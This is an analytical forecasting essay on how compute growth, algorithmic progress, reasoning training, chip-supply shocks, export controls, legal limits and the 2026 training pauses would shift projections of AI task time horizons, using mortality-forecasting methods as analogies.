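Algorithms improve because developers run experiments:

yearly improvement in A = constant × A^(1−φ) × E^λ

E is the compute that developers spend on experiments. λ measures how much extra progress comes from extra experiments, and φ measures how much harder new improvements become as algorithms get better. Dividing both sides by A gives

growth of A = constant × E^λ / A^φ

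More experiments raise this growth rate and better algorithms lower it. It settles where the two effects balance, which happens when λ × growth of E equals φ × growth of A. So

growth of A = (λ/φ) × growth of E

Whitfill and colleagues take a value of 0.95 for λ/φ at OpenAI. If experimental compute quadruples every year, algorithms then improve 3.7-fold a year. They also assume that companies split compute between experiments and training in constant proportions, so both kinds grow at the same rate and the equations combine into

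growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/φ) × growth of compute

Halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon, because it slows both the growth of training runs and the search for better algorithms.

The second effect takes time. If λ is 1 and compute quadruples every year, algorithmic progress closes half the gap to its new rate in about six months. If compute only doubles every year, closing half the gap takes a year. Whitfill and colleagues leave out this delay, so in their forecasts a compute slowdown takes effect somewhat too early.

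Their forecast doesn't require separate values for γ and λ/φ. They divide the past growth of OpenAI's time horizon by the past growth of its research compute and multiply the ratio by future compute growth. The two have grown at nearly the same rate, so the ratio is close to 1. In the regression above, this means setting b to zero, as in the top row of the table. The data can't show that b is zero, so the forecast depends on the theory behind that choice.

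### The test on Llama and Qwen

The theory implies that γ stays constant as compute grows. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on two families of openly available models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Compute varies within each family while the training method stays nearly fixed. The history of frontier models lacks this kind of variation.

They estimated time horizons from benchmark scores and also ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does. This gave 30 data points covering about four orders of magnitude of compute. They fitted one slope to all the points, with a separate starting level for each combination of model family and benchmark. The shared slope accounted for 91% of the variation that the starting levels left unexplained.

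The largest models did slightly worse than the line predicted, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same amount of text, which left the largest model with little data for its size. Whitfill and colleagues therefore replaced each model's compute with the smallest amount that could have reached the same training loss (a measure of prediction error) if model size and data had been optimally balanced. The fit rose to 95% and the elasticity was 0.454, which means that doubling training compute lengthens the time horizon by 37% and a tenfold increase lengthens it 2.8-fold.

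A curve with diminishing returns fitted slightly better, at 97%. Whitfill and colleagues describe the evidence as limited because it comes from only two families. Both families date from 2024, before reasoning models spread, so the elasticity may have changed since.

The test also covers only the direct effect of training compute. It doesn't show that algorithmic progress depends on experimental compute, which the halving result assumes. Suppose compute quadruples every year and algorithms improve 3.5-fold. With an elasticity of 0.454, the horizon grows by 1.73 doublings a year. If compute growth halves and algorithmic progress halves with it, the growth rate falls by 50%, to 0.86. If algorithmic progress continues unchanged, the rate falls by only 26%, to 1.27.

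Whitfill and colleagues tested one alternative in which human researchers also contribute to algorithmic progress. With OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth lowered horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. Cunningham and colleagues cite staff growth of two- to threefold a year at leading companies. If staff grow 2.5-fold a year, the same formula gives a fall of about 38%.

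How far researchers can make up for scarce compute is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues report that an attempt to estimate this from changes in relative prices was inconclusive. They also cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its 2024 research compute on experiments and 10% on final training runs. This suggests that experiments are valuable, but not that running fewer would slow progress proportionally. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that the model excludes the possibility that AI systems speed up research without extra compute.

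The speed-up since 2024 fits the model less well. Training compute kept growing about fivefold a year, while the time horizon's growth rose well above its earlier rate. If the horizon's growth were always proportional to compute growth, the speed-up could only have happened by chance. Compute has the same weakness as HIV prevalence had in Botswana. A forecaster may still need compute to predict a slowdown, but it does not explain the one change in rate AI forecasters have observed.

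### How much a compute slowdown would delay

Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's own projections of its computing budget up to 2030 to produce dates. The projections have compute growing at about its past rate until 2028 and then slowing. For the years after 2030, they kept the 2029–2030 growth rate. They assumed throughout that computing power per dollar keeps improving as it did from 2018 to 2025.

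AI then reaches a one-month time horizon at 50% success in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% success, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the remaining growth comes after the slowdown. If growth halves at the start of 2028, from 1.86 doublings a year to 0.93, a milestone three doublings away at that point takes 3.2 years instead of 1.6, and one six doublings away takes 6.5 instead of 3.2.

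Diminishing returns make the delays longer. When Whitfill and colleagues assumed that the elasticity falls as compute rises, their projected delay in reaching a one-week horizon grew from two years to seven.

Progress in 2026 has already weakened the shorter of these forecasts. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026, which is 3.8 doublings short of a month of work (167 hours). Even at the old rate of 1.86 doublings a year, AI would reach a one-month horizon by early 2028, before most of the projected slowdown. The four-year delay to that horizon at 50% success would largely disappear. If the model's horizon was instead 5.3 hours, the bottom of METR's interval, AI would get there in late 2028 at the same rate. The argument about delays still applies to later milestones.

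### How fast algorithms improve

If algorithms improve quickly for reasons unrelated to compute, a compute slowdown matters less. If algorithmic progress were 10-fold a year instead of 3.5-fold, halving compute growth would slow growth in the time horizon by 19% instead of 26%. Published estimates of algorithmic progress differ by more than these two rates do.

The table gives the factor by which the compute needed for a given capability falls each year. The most common estimate, threefold, comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a much higher one. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews these and other estimates and adds a best guess that includes the training developers do after a model has learned from its main body of text.

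| Source | What it covers | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Time horizon | 3.5-fold | 2 to 37 |
| Ho and colleagues | Combined benchmark scores | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| Epoch AI | Best guess, all training | 10-fold | 2 to 50 (80% interval) |
| MIRI | Catching up with earlier models | 20-fold | 2 to 200 (80% interval) |

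Epoch AI gives the first range after an update to the data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study for a range of two- to sixfold, which is much narrower than any in the table and probably makes readers too confident.

The ranges are wide mainly because researchers measure algorithmic progress as whatever compute does not explain. Ho and colleagues found that frontier capability rose by 0.55 units a year on their scale. Let k be the gain in capability when compute grows by a factor of e, or about 2.7. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year, which is 1.5 in natural logarithms, then

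log of yearly algorithmic progress = 0.55/k − 1.5

They estimated k from three generations of Meta's models: 0.18 for LLaMA, 0.20 for LLaMA 2 and 0.12 for LLaMA 3.1. The formula converts these to algorithmic progress of 4.7-, 3.5- and 22-fold a year, close to the published figures of 5, 4 and 20. A lower k attributes more of the growth to algorithms and also means that each unit of that growth would have taken more compute, so a small change in k has a large effect on the estimate. This is the same problem as separating b from γ, with k in place of γ.

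MIRI's higher figure measures catch-up progress, which is how quickly the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls. For each level, MIRI fits a line through the models that reached it with the least compute. The median line gives 16-fold progress a year, and a weighted average gives about 60-fold. Catch-up progress includes gains from distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI cites an early example in which the small model kept 97% of the larger one's capability with 3% of the training compute. But distillation needs the larger model to exist already, so it can't push the frontier forward in the same way. The 60-fold figure is therefore unsuitable for forecasting frontier capability.

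*The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year, because of competition and cheaper hardware as well as better algorithms. The paper compared only open models and removed the fall in hardware prices to estimate algorithmic progress at about threefold a year, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. That rate agrees with the most common estimate for training, but it refers to the cost of running a model. A company can cut running costs by training a smaller model for longer, which may raise the training compute needed for the same capability.

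### Gains that grow with compute

All the estimates above assume that a better algorithm reduces the compute needed by a fixed factor. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption by training small language models with and without the main innovations of the past decade. Earlier work had estimated a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. At small scale, the tested innovations together accounted for less than a tenfold gain.

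They found that the missing gains may depend on scale. The Transformer, the design behind current language models, replaced an older kind of network, the LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extrapolated to the compute of frontier models in 2023, the experiments and estimates from other studies account for a 3,360-fold gain. The switch to Transformers and a later correction to how developers balance model size against training data account for 88% of this gain on a logarithmic scale.

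Researchers tracking efficiency over time would see it rise each year even if developers were mainly using more compute on an old invention. *Algorithmic progress in language models* left such effects of compute on efficiency out of its main model because they looked negligible in its data.

Cunningham and colleagues use an extreme example to show what this could mean for a forecast. Suppose capability equals compute multiplied by the smaller of compute and algorithmic quality. With compute at 100 and algorithmic quality at 50, capability is 5,000. Better algorithms can raise capability to 10,000, but no further until compute grows.

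If gains depend on scale, a compute slowdown would reduce measured algorithmic progress even if experiments continued at full speed. This supports Whitfill and colleagues' conclusion for a different reason, and raises the likely fall in horizon growth from 26% towards 50%. However, the evidence comes from very small models. Epoch AI points out that the experiments stopped at about 10^18 operations and that Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated the results to 10^23, a factor of 100,000. Cunningham and colleagues add that developers may have found algorithms suited to large scale because they were scaling up, and might look for other kinds if compute stopped growing.

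Epoch AI also suspects that better training data explains much of what researchers call algorithmic progress. It notes in its February 2026 review that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and scale-dependent algorithms can't easily explain that improvement. Spending on data could therefore be a useful covariate, but Cunningham and colleagues found hardly any estimates of it.

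### Reasoning training as a cause

Reasoning training is the most plausible cause of the speed-up since 2024. A forecaster can represent it with a variable that is 0 before a company adopts it and 1 afterwards. The variable produces a one-time gain if it is added to an equation for the level of capability, and a lasting increase in the growth rate if it is added to an equation for growth. Godwin and Raftery faced a similar choice between using the change in untreated HIV and using its level.

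Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimated the size of the initial gain. The researchers measured how benchmark scores rise with compute among OpenAI's ordinary models, then worked out how much more compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, a reasoning model probably built from GPT-4o. On a test of difficult science questions, it would have needed about nine times as much. Comparisons between two Claude models gave results from 1 to 100 times, with a central estimate of about 10.

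With the elasticity of 0.454, a tenfold gain in compute adds 1.5 doublings to the time horizon. From GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon grew by six doublings, compared with 2.9 at the long-run rate. A one-time gain of this size accounts for about half of the excess. If yearly shocks are 0.7 doublings, subtracting this gain reduces the excess from 3.6 to 1.9 standard deviations above the long-run rate. This makes the case for a lasting change in rate much weaker. The calculation is rough because the tenfold figure comes from science and mathematics benchmarks, not METR's tasks, and the elasticity comes from ordinary models.

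Forecasters who expect growth to slow again argue that the faster pace came from a temporary catch-up in spending. Reasoning models learn through reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error that at first used only a small share of training compute. Suppose that share starts at 1% and grows fivefold a year. It would reach 5% after one year and 25% after two, then hit the 100% limit during the third. After that, reinforcement learning could grow only as fast as total training compute, so shifting compute to it would no longer add to growth. HIV treatment similarly stopped adding to gains in life expectancy once it had spread.

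A temporary rise in the growth rate permanently raises the level relative to the old trend. If the doubling time fell from seven months to three and a half for two years and then returned to seven, the time horizon would end up about 11 times as long as on the old trend, but would grow no faster than before. A forecaster who extended the faster rate for another two years would predict a time horizon about 11 times too long.

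In Epoch AI's comparison of curves, reasoning models started higher and also followed a steeper trend, which is the evidence for a lasting change. But Epoch AI also notes that heavier reinforcement learning, longer chains of reasoning and more compute for running models all arrived within the same few months. Their effects are as hard to separate as those of compute and time. In the Claude comparison, about half of the gain came from training and half from letting the model think for longer, which made its output 10 to 20 times as long. Growth from longer thinking can continue only while users or companies are willing to pay for it.

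The gain also varied by task. For one Claude model, it was four times as large on a mathematics contest as on the science questions. About a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch AI examined showed no improvement. A coefficient estimated from mathematics would therefore overstate the effect on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

On this evidence, a forecaster should include a one-time gain of one or two doublings and give substantial weight to both a return to the old growth rate and continued growth at the faster rate. METR's November 2026 results show no clear slowdown on tasks with checkable answers, which favours the faster rate for now. Companies could help settle this by publishing what share of their training compute goes to reinforcement learning.

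### Partial pooling with three families of models

The weighting that Raftery and colleagues used for countries can also combine estimates of how strongly capability responds to compute. Statisticians call it partial pooling, because each estimate moves part of the way towards the average. (Whitfill and colleagues pooled completely when they gave both families the same slope, and so did Godwin and Raftery with their single HIV coefficient.)

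For example, Ho and colleagues' three values of k have an average of 0.167 and a standard deviation of 0.042. If each value had a standard error of 0.03, the variance of the true values between families would be about 0.042² − 0.03² ≈ 0.029², a standard deviation of about 0.029. The weight on a family's own estimate would then be 0.029² / (0.029² + 0.03²), or about a half, so each estimate would move halfway to the average.

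| Family | k on its own | k after pooling | Algorithmic progress before pooling | After pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.173 | 4.7-fold a year | 5.4-fold |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.183 | 3.5-fold | 4.5-fold |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.143 | 22-fold | 10-fold |

Pooling makes the estimate for LLaMA 3.1, which Ho and colleagues distrust, less extreme. But a forecast concerns a model family that does not exist yet. Its k could be anywhere from about 0.09 to 0.24, allowing for differences between families and uncertainty in the average. That range corresponds to algorithmic progress of 2- to 80-fold a year.

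Three families are also too few to estimate how much families differ. The measured standard deviation is 0.042, but the 95% interval for the true value runs from 0.022 to 0.26. With 40 families and the same measured value, it would run from 0.034 to 0.054. All three families come from one company, so they are not independent.

### What else could be pooled

AI companies look like the closest equivalent of countries, but their compute has grown at similar rates. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that compute spending was growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. That is a difference of only 0.4 doublings a year. Companies also buy similar chips, hire each other's researchers and copy each other's methods. If the yearly shocks of five companies have a correlation of 0.8, they give as much information about a common growth rate as 1.2 independent companies would:

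5 / (1 + 4 × 0.8) = 1.2

Copying also makes comparisons between companies understate the effect of compute. If one company spends more on experiments and gains a full doubling of its time horizon, while a rival copies enough to gain 0.6 of a doubling, the difference between them is only 0.4 doublings. This was less of a problem when comparing countries with HIV, because one country's treatment programme does little for life expectancy in another.

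The gap between American and Chinese models suggests that copying is widespread. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes companies, many of them Chinese, that compete with rivals holding ten times as much compute. If all capability growth came from a company's own compute, as in the top row of the first regression table, a tenfold gap would put a company about 20 months behind at the long-run rate. If every company had the same algorithms and only training compute differed, the elasticity of 0.454 would imply a lag of about 10 months. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023. This is closer to the 10-month estimate, though the compute gap varies between companies and over time.

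Epoch AI identifies several ways that methods spread between companies, including published research, staff who change employers and training on a rival's outputs. Several companies released reasoning models within months of o1. According to Epoch AI, the most capable open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed closed ones by only four months on average since January 2026. A company whose own compute stalls may therefore keep improving by copying others, but an industry-wide compute slowdown would also remove the source of those gains. An elasticity estimated from differences between companies would understate how much an industry-wide slowdown in compute reduces capability growth.

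US export controls on AI chips could eventually provide better evidence. If they made Chinese compute grow much more slowly than American compute for several years, the two countries would differ in the growth of the covariate as well as its level. Epoch AI thinks the overall compute gap has not changed much so far. Even if it widens, a forecaster would need to allow for Chinese companies training on the outputs of American models.

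Benchmarks are easier to pool because there are many of them. A hierarchical model could give each benchmark its own elasticity and gain from reasoning training, which would help forecast performance on kinds of work with few measurements. But all these benchmarks test AI models built by the same companies during the same years, so adding a benchmark improves the measurement of that one history without providing a second.

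Other technologies do have separate histories. The 53 technologies in Farmer and Lafond's study can inform a forecaster's assumptions about the size of yearly shocks, and series with clear changes in trend could show how often growth rates change. But these technologies have no time horizon, so forecasters can't use them to estimate the elasticity of time horizon to compute. The best source for that estimate is experiments that vary compute while holding the training method fixed. They serve the same purpose as clinical studies did for HIV treatment.

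## Project compute and allow for sudden interruptions

Even a forecaster who knew the elasticity exactly would have to predict how much compute developers will have, just as Godwin and Raftery had to project HIV. A covariate improves a forecast only to the extent that the forecaster can predict the covariate.

### How errors in the compute path widen the forecast

Suppose yearly growth in the time horizon has a standard deviation of 0.7 doublings (a variance of 0.49), yearly compute growth has a standard deviation of 1 doubling, and the elasticity is 0.5. Compute growth then contributes 0.5² × 1² = 0.25 to the variance, leaving 0.24 unexplained. The intervals in the table don't include uncertainty about the average growth rate.

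| What the forecaster can predict about compute growth | Variance per year | 95% interval four years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Every year's growth | 0.24 | ±1.9 doublings |
| Half of the variation around the average | 0.365 | ±2.4 |
| Only the average | 0.49 | ±2.7 |

The last row also gives the interval for a forecast with no covariate. A forecaster who knows only the average growth of compute therefore gains nothing from including compute as a covariate, however strongly capability depends on it. A hindcast that uses the recorded compute figures tests only the first row.

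A fuller formula starts from the baseline, in which past growth continues, and adds the effect of compute leaving its old path. Let D be the number of doublings by which the forecaster expects compute to end up above or below that path, and V the variance of that number. The elasticity is γ and its standard error is s. If the errors are independent,

variance = σ²(h + h²/T) + γ²V + s²D² + s²V

The first term is the baseline's variance. The second comes from uncertainty about the compute path, and the third from uncertainty about how strongly capability responds to compute. The third term is zero if compute stays on its old path, and it grows with the square of compute's departure from that path. The forecaster therefore needs the elasticity when compute growth changes, and a poor estimate of it adds little variance before then.

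### The case for a slowdown and the case against

OpenAI's own plans suggest that its compute growth won't slow until about 2028. Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on those plans, but they call the resulting scenario mainly illustrative. To convert OpenAI's spending into operations, they had to guess which chips it used, what it paid for them and how heavily it used them, so the underlying compute series is rough. They also built a web app that converts any compute path into a time-horizon path, so forecasters can replace OpenAI's plans with other assumptions.

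Recent spending is also evidence for continued growth. Epoch AI reports that budgets at OpenAI and Anthropic grow three- to fourfold a year. If a dollar also buys 40% more compute each year, the amount of compute these companies could buy would grow 4.2- to 5.6-fold a year, close to the past fivefold rate.

Budgets can't support fivefold annual compute growth for long. With the same 40% gain in compute per dollar, spending would have to rise 3.6-fold a year. A company that spends $20 billion on compute in 2026 would need to spend about $3.3 trillion in 2030, roughly a tenth of the US economy.

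Electricity sets a similar limit. If computing per watt also improves by 40% a year, a 300-megawatt training site in 2026 would have to grow to 49 gigawatts by 2030, the output of about 50 large nuclear reactors. Developers can spread a training run over several sites, which makes it easier to connect to the grid but doesn't reduce the total power needed. They can also train for longer. Doubling the length of a run doubles its compute once without changing the growth rate, and a company can't keep doubling the length of its runs.

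Edelman and Ho (2025), whom Whitfill and colleagues cite on the possibility of a slowdown, argued that compute growth would slow because larger projects take longer to build. At fivefold annual growth, compute rises tenfold every 1.43 years. If developers keep starting projects on that schedule but each tenfold increase in size adds a year to construction, each tenfold step arrives 2.43 years after the last, and growth falls to 2.6-fold a year. If construction times instead rose by a year only once, growth would return to fivefold after a one-year delay.

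Long construction times make the near future easier to predict, because most sites that will open within a year are already under construction. V should therefore start small and grow quickly. The table shows three paths in which compute grows fivefold until the end of 2027 and at different rates after that. The last two columns use Whitfill and colleagues' elasticity of 0.454. The first of these leaves algorithmic progress unaffected, and the second slows it along with compute, as their model assumes.

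| Compute growth from 2028 | Compute at the end of 2030 (end of 2026 = 1) | Time horizon compared with the top row, if only training compute matters | If algorithms also slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fivefold a year | 625 | 1 | 1 |
| 2.6-fold: construction times keep lengthening | 86 | 2.5 times shorter | 5.8 times shorter |
| 1.5-fold: budgets grow only 7% a year | 17 | 5.2 times shorter | 24 times shorter |

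The top path requires budgets to rise about 160-fold in four years, so it deserves the least weight. The bottom path requires investors to stop expanding budgets almost at once, although spending was still growing three- to fourfold in late 2026. Weights of 20%, 50% and 30%, from top to bottom, seem reasonable but are a judgement. They give an expected shortfall of 3.0 doublings of compute by 2030, with a variance of 3.3.

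In the AI baseline with six yearly steps, the 95% interval four years ahead was ±3.5 doublings. If the elasticity has a standard error of 0.1, these paths widen the interval to ±4.0 doublings when only training compute matters, or ±4.8 when algorithms slow too. They also lower the average forecast by 1.4 doublings in the first case and 2.7 in the second.

Adding compute therefore widens this forecast's interval. Past compute growth was so steady that including it does not reduce σ, and uncertainty about its future path adds to the forecast's uncertainty. The wider interval is still better, because the baseline leaves out the possibility that compute growth slows.

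### How mortality models handle COVID-19

Some interruptions have no measured cause that a forecaster could project years ahead. A demographer in 2015 could not have forecast COVID-19 from a covariate, but could have allowed for some pandemic at an unknown date. Demographers usually do this by adding random jumps to the Lee-Carter index.

Goes, Barigou and Leucht (2023), in *Bayesian mortality modelling with pandemics*, proposed a jump that fades. In a simplified form with a single index, the equations are

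index(t) = random walk with drift + J(t)

J(t) = a × J(t−1) + N(t) × Y(t)

N(t) is 1 if a new shock occurs in year t, which happens with probability p, and 0 otherwise. Y(t) is the random size of the shock, and a is the share that survives into the next year. The jump lasts one year if a is 0 and would be permanent if a were 1, which the model rules out. The US estimate of a is about 0.39, so about 39% of a shock remains after one year and 15% after two. To forecast, a demographer draws N and Y for each future year, updates J, and repeats the simulation thousands of times.

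These choices matter most for long-range intervals. If v is the variance of N × Y, one-year jumps add v to the forecast variance at any horizon. Fading jumps add at most v/(1 − a²), while permanent jumps add v for each year of the forecast. The next table shows these effects for the AI baseline, with a 10% chance each year of a shock that cuts the quantity to a quarter of its expected value. The last row is an extension for AI, in which the shock instead permanently lowers the growth rate by half a doubling per year.

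| Type of shock | Interval 2 years ahead | Interval 10 years ahead | Change in the average forecast at 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | ±2.2 doublings | ±7.1 | 0 |
| Lasts one year | ±2.5 | ±7.2 | −0.2 doublings |
| Fades, with a = 0.39 | ±2.6 | ±7.2 | −0.3 |
| Permanent change in level | ±2.8 | ±8.0 | −2.0 |
| Permanent change in rate | ±2.3 | ±9.1 | −2.8 |

The rate change barely widens the interval two years ahead, but ten years ahead it adds more width than any other source of uncertainty. A forecaster who checks a model only against short-range forecasts could easily leave the rate change out. The intervals are approximate because rare downward shocks make the lower side longer than the upper side.

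Schnürch, Kleinow and Wagner (2023), in *Accounting for COVID-19-type shocks in mortality modeling*, compared several approaches on 27 populations, made up of men, women and the total population in each of nine European countries. With data up to 2019, a statistical test did not reject a normal distribution of yearly changes in any of the populations. When they moved the data forward to include 2020, the test rejected it in 12.

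They first tried replacing the 2020 data with a forecast from earlier data, and separately tried giving the year a dummy variable, as Lee and Carter had done for 1918. Both methods produced narrower intervals for 2050 and lower forecasts of death rates than a random walk fitted to all the data. Both methods also did worst in a scenario where the pandemic permanently interrupted progress.

Models with one-year jumps also tended to give narrow intervals for 2050. Such a model attributes the extreme year to a jump, which lowers its estimate of ordinary volatility, and the jump does not carry over into later years. A plain random walk instead counts the extreme year as ordinary volatility, which makes its intervals too wide, as with the 1918 influenza. For Poland, which had a large shock in 2020, the random walk gave the widest interval of the four methods plotted.

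A third approach switches at random between a calm state and a volatile one. It gave very wide intervals for some countries. In Italy, the volatile state had a standard deviation of 1.7, and the yearly chance of entering it was 4.9%.

Schnürch and colleagues preferred a method called peaks over threshold, which uses a normal distribution for ordinary years and a separate distribution, suited to extreme values, for changes above a high threshold. In a hindcast for 2011–2020, the central forecasts of all the methods had similar errors, but peaks over threshold and the switching model had better coverage at longer horizons. No method reached 95% coverage, partly because the intervals left out uncertainty in the estimated parameters.

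A forecaster must also choose where the forecast starts. Peaks over threshold starts from the actual 2020 value, so it carries the whole shock forward unless the forecaster corrects the starting point. *Assessing the impact of the COVID-19 shock* (2021) found that COVID-19 still had a clear effect on short-term forecasts even when 2020 had little or no weight in estimating the trend. A compute forecast that leaves out a paused year when estimating growth may have the same problem if it starts from that year's value.

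### How often do shocks happen?

Jump models need an annual probability of a shock, which is hard to estimate from a single event. Liu and Zhou (2026), in *The Long Shadow of Pandemic*, fitted a model to US death rates for 1968–2023, a period with one major shock. They estimated the probability at 1.9% a year, or about one shock in 53 years. The standard error they report implies a 95% interval from 0.3% to 12%, or from one shock in about 380 years to one in eight. They could not estimate how much shocks vary in size, so they set that variation to zero.

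Training compute has grown quickly since 2010 without a collapse in supply. Those sixteen years are strong evidence only against a yearly probability of collapse above about 17%, so a forecaster can't use the AI record to choose between 1% and 10%.

Schnürch and colleagues partly solved this problem for mortality. They estimated the size and frequency of shocks from all the available data, which for some countries covered more than a century, and the ordinary trend from only the latest 30 years. This gave better central forecasts than fitting the whole model to the long record, except in 2020. An AI forecaster could take the trend from recent AI data and the frequency of supply shocks from the longer history of the chip industry. That history offers little evidence about political decisions to restrict AI, so the forecaster would still have to judge their probability.

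Shocks also don't always peak at the start. Liu and Zhou let the pandemic's effect on each cause of death follow its own curve. For deaths among US men from accidents, drug overdoses and other external causes, their parameters imply that the effect was about 110% of its 2020 size in 2021 and still 73% in 2023. Direct deaths from COVID-19, which they grouped with other causes, faded much faster. But only three years of data followed the shock, so the later part of each curve depends on the formula they chose.

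The effects of losing chip supply could similarly become visible in AI capability only after a delay. Developers would keep the chips they already had, and models trained before the crisis would continue to reach users for months.

### Export controls and a crisis in Taiwan

Export controls can change either the level or the growth rate of compute in the country they target, depending on how governments write the rule. A rule that lets exporters sell chips that are always one generation behind changes the level, because the country stays behind by a fixed amount of time. For example, if the older chips halve the country's compute and compute grows fivefold a year, the lag is about five months.

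A fixed ceiling on chip performance, by contrast, changes the targeted country's rate of compute growth, unless the country develops its own chips or raises spending to compensate. If computing per dollar improves by 40% a year elsewhere and not at all under the ceiling, the country's disadvantage grows by 40% a year and reaches a factor of 5.4 after five years. In both cases, a forecast for the industry's frontier may need little adjustment if the leading developers are in countries that the controls do not target.

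Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, so a blockade or war there would affect every leading developer. Sarma and colleagues use a Taiwan crisis as an example of an event that requires thorough planning even if it seems unlikely. Suppose developers get no new chips for two years. Their existing chips would keep available compute roughly flat, whereas fivefold annual growth would have raised it 25-fold. If that growth then resumes, compute stays at one twenty-fifth of its old path, a permanent change in level equal to a two-year delay. With an elasticity of 0.454, the time horizon would be about a quarter as long as it would have been without the interruption, even if algorithms kept improving at the old pace.

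Rebuilding could change that outcome. If new factories elsewhere can expand only slowly, growth stays lower and the crisis becomes a rate change as well. If manufacturers overbuild in response, some of the loss fades.

A prediction interval can exclude such an event completely. If the chance of a crisis is 0.5% a year, it is about 2% over four years. A 95% interval leaves out the worst 2.5% of outcomes, so it excludes the crisis. At 2% a year, the chance over four years is about 8%, and the 95% interval includes the crisis, but an 80% interval, which leaves out the worst 10%, does not. A forecaster should therefore publish the crisis as a separate scenario with its own probability. Sarma and colleagues similarly recommend using forecasts to structure scenarios.

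### Legal limits

Legal limits on AI can apply to sales, training or the use of AI in research. Sales restrictions have the least lasting effect. Parekh (2026) reports in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* that in June 2026 the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted access to OpenAI's. Such restrictions cause a temporary departure from the trend in a series that tracks the best publicly available model. They need not affect a series that tracks training compute, because a company can train a model while it cannot sell one.

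A legal cap on the size of training runs would be much more serious. It would have no effect until developers reached it, and then training compute would stop growing. Algorithms could still improve, so capability growth would slow rather than stop.

Waiting periods are harder to classify. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a law that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve later models. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates the effect using a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the rule began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement, it would delay full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months.

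The delay is longer for the later milestone because the wait recurs with each new model. A waiting period therefore acts more like a rate change than a single delay, although Lifland describes both estimates as highly uncertain. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Lifland estimates that it would delay the two milestones by about two and four weeks if it stayed in place throughout the period of rapid AI-driven progress that the group expects.

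None of this shows that governments will slow AI development. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which said the world lacks the tools for a slowdown and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. A forecaster should give a legal slowdown some probability and revise that probability as laws pass, instead of building a slowdown into the central path.

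### The 2026 pauses

In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower improvement in AI capabilities. According to Parekh, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed within a day. If companies kept such a voluntary commitment, the growth rate would change. But each company has a strong reason not to slow down if its rivals don't, so a public statement is weak evidence that growth will slow.

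The actual pauses were much smaller. OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it had stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. Lotz (2026) reported on 30 November, in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, that Anthropic was delaying pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, for at least six weeks.

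Lifland reports that, in the AI Futures Project's model, a six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, or 5–7% of the delay. The group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic delayed one training run but did not stop its research, so its staff could continue to improve algorithms and run experiments. Other companies could also continue their work.

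This estimate comes from a simulation, since nobody can observe when those capabilities would have arrived without the delay. It also depends on how progress is divided between pretraining and other research in the model. A forecaster who believes new capabilities come mostly from larger pretraining runs should expect a longer delay, up to the full six weeks if nothing else contributes.

The data are unlikely to settle the question. At METR's doubling time of 131 days, a full six-week delay would leave the time horizon about 20% below its old path, and a delay of two and a half days about 1% below. Yearly shocks of 0.7 doublings typically raise the horizon by more than 60% or lower it by nearly 40%, so even a 20% drop would be hard to see. OpenAI's eleven-day pause would lower the horizon by about 6% if all frontier progress had stopped for that time, and by less if only OpenAI's had.

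Both pauses are one-time changes in level if companies return to their earlier pace. The delay would appear as a shift of six weeks or more in a record of Anthropic's largest training runs, but it may set capability back by only a few days. A forecaster who applied the six-week shift directly to capability would then overstate the estimated capability delay by a factor of 14 to 21.

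## Allow for AI speeding up its own development

Godwin and Raftery could project the HIV epidemic first and then put the result into their equation for life expectancy, because a country's life expectancy has little effect on how many of its people have untreated HIV. But AI developers use their own models to do research, so a better model in 2027 can raise the rate of improvement in 2028. A forecaster therefore has to project capability and research together, one period at a time, and an error in either carries over to the other.

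The loop also makes coefficients harder to estimate. If a lucky breakthrough raises capability, and developers then use the better model to do more research, research effort and capability rise together even if the extra effort achieves little. A regression would then overestimate how much research effort raises capability.

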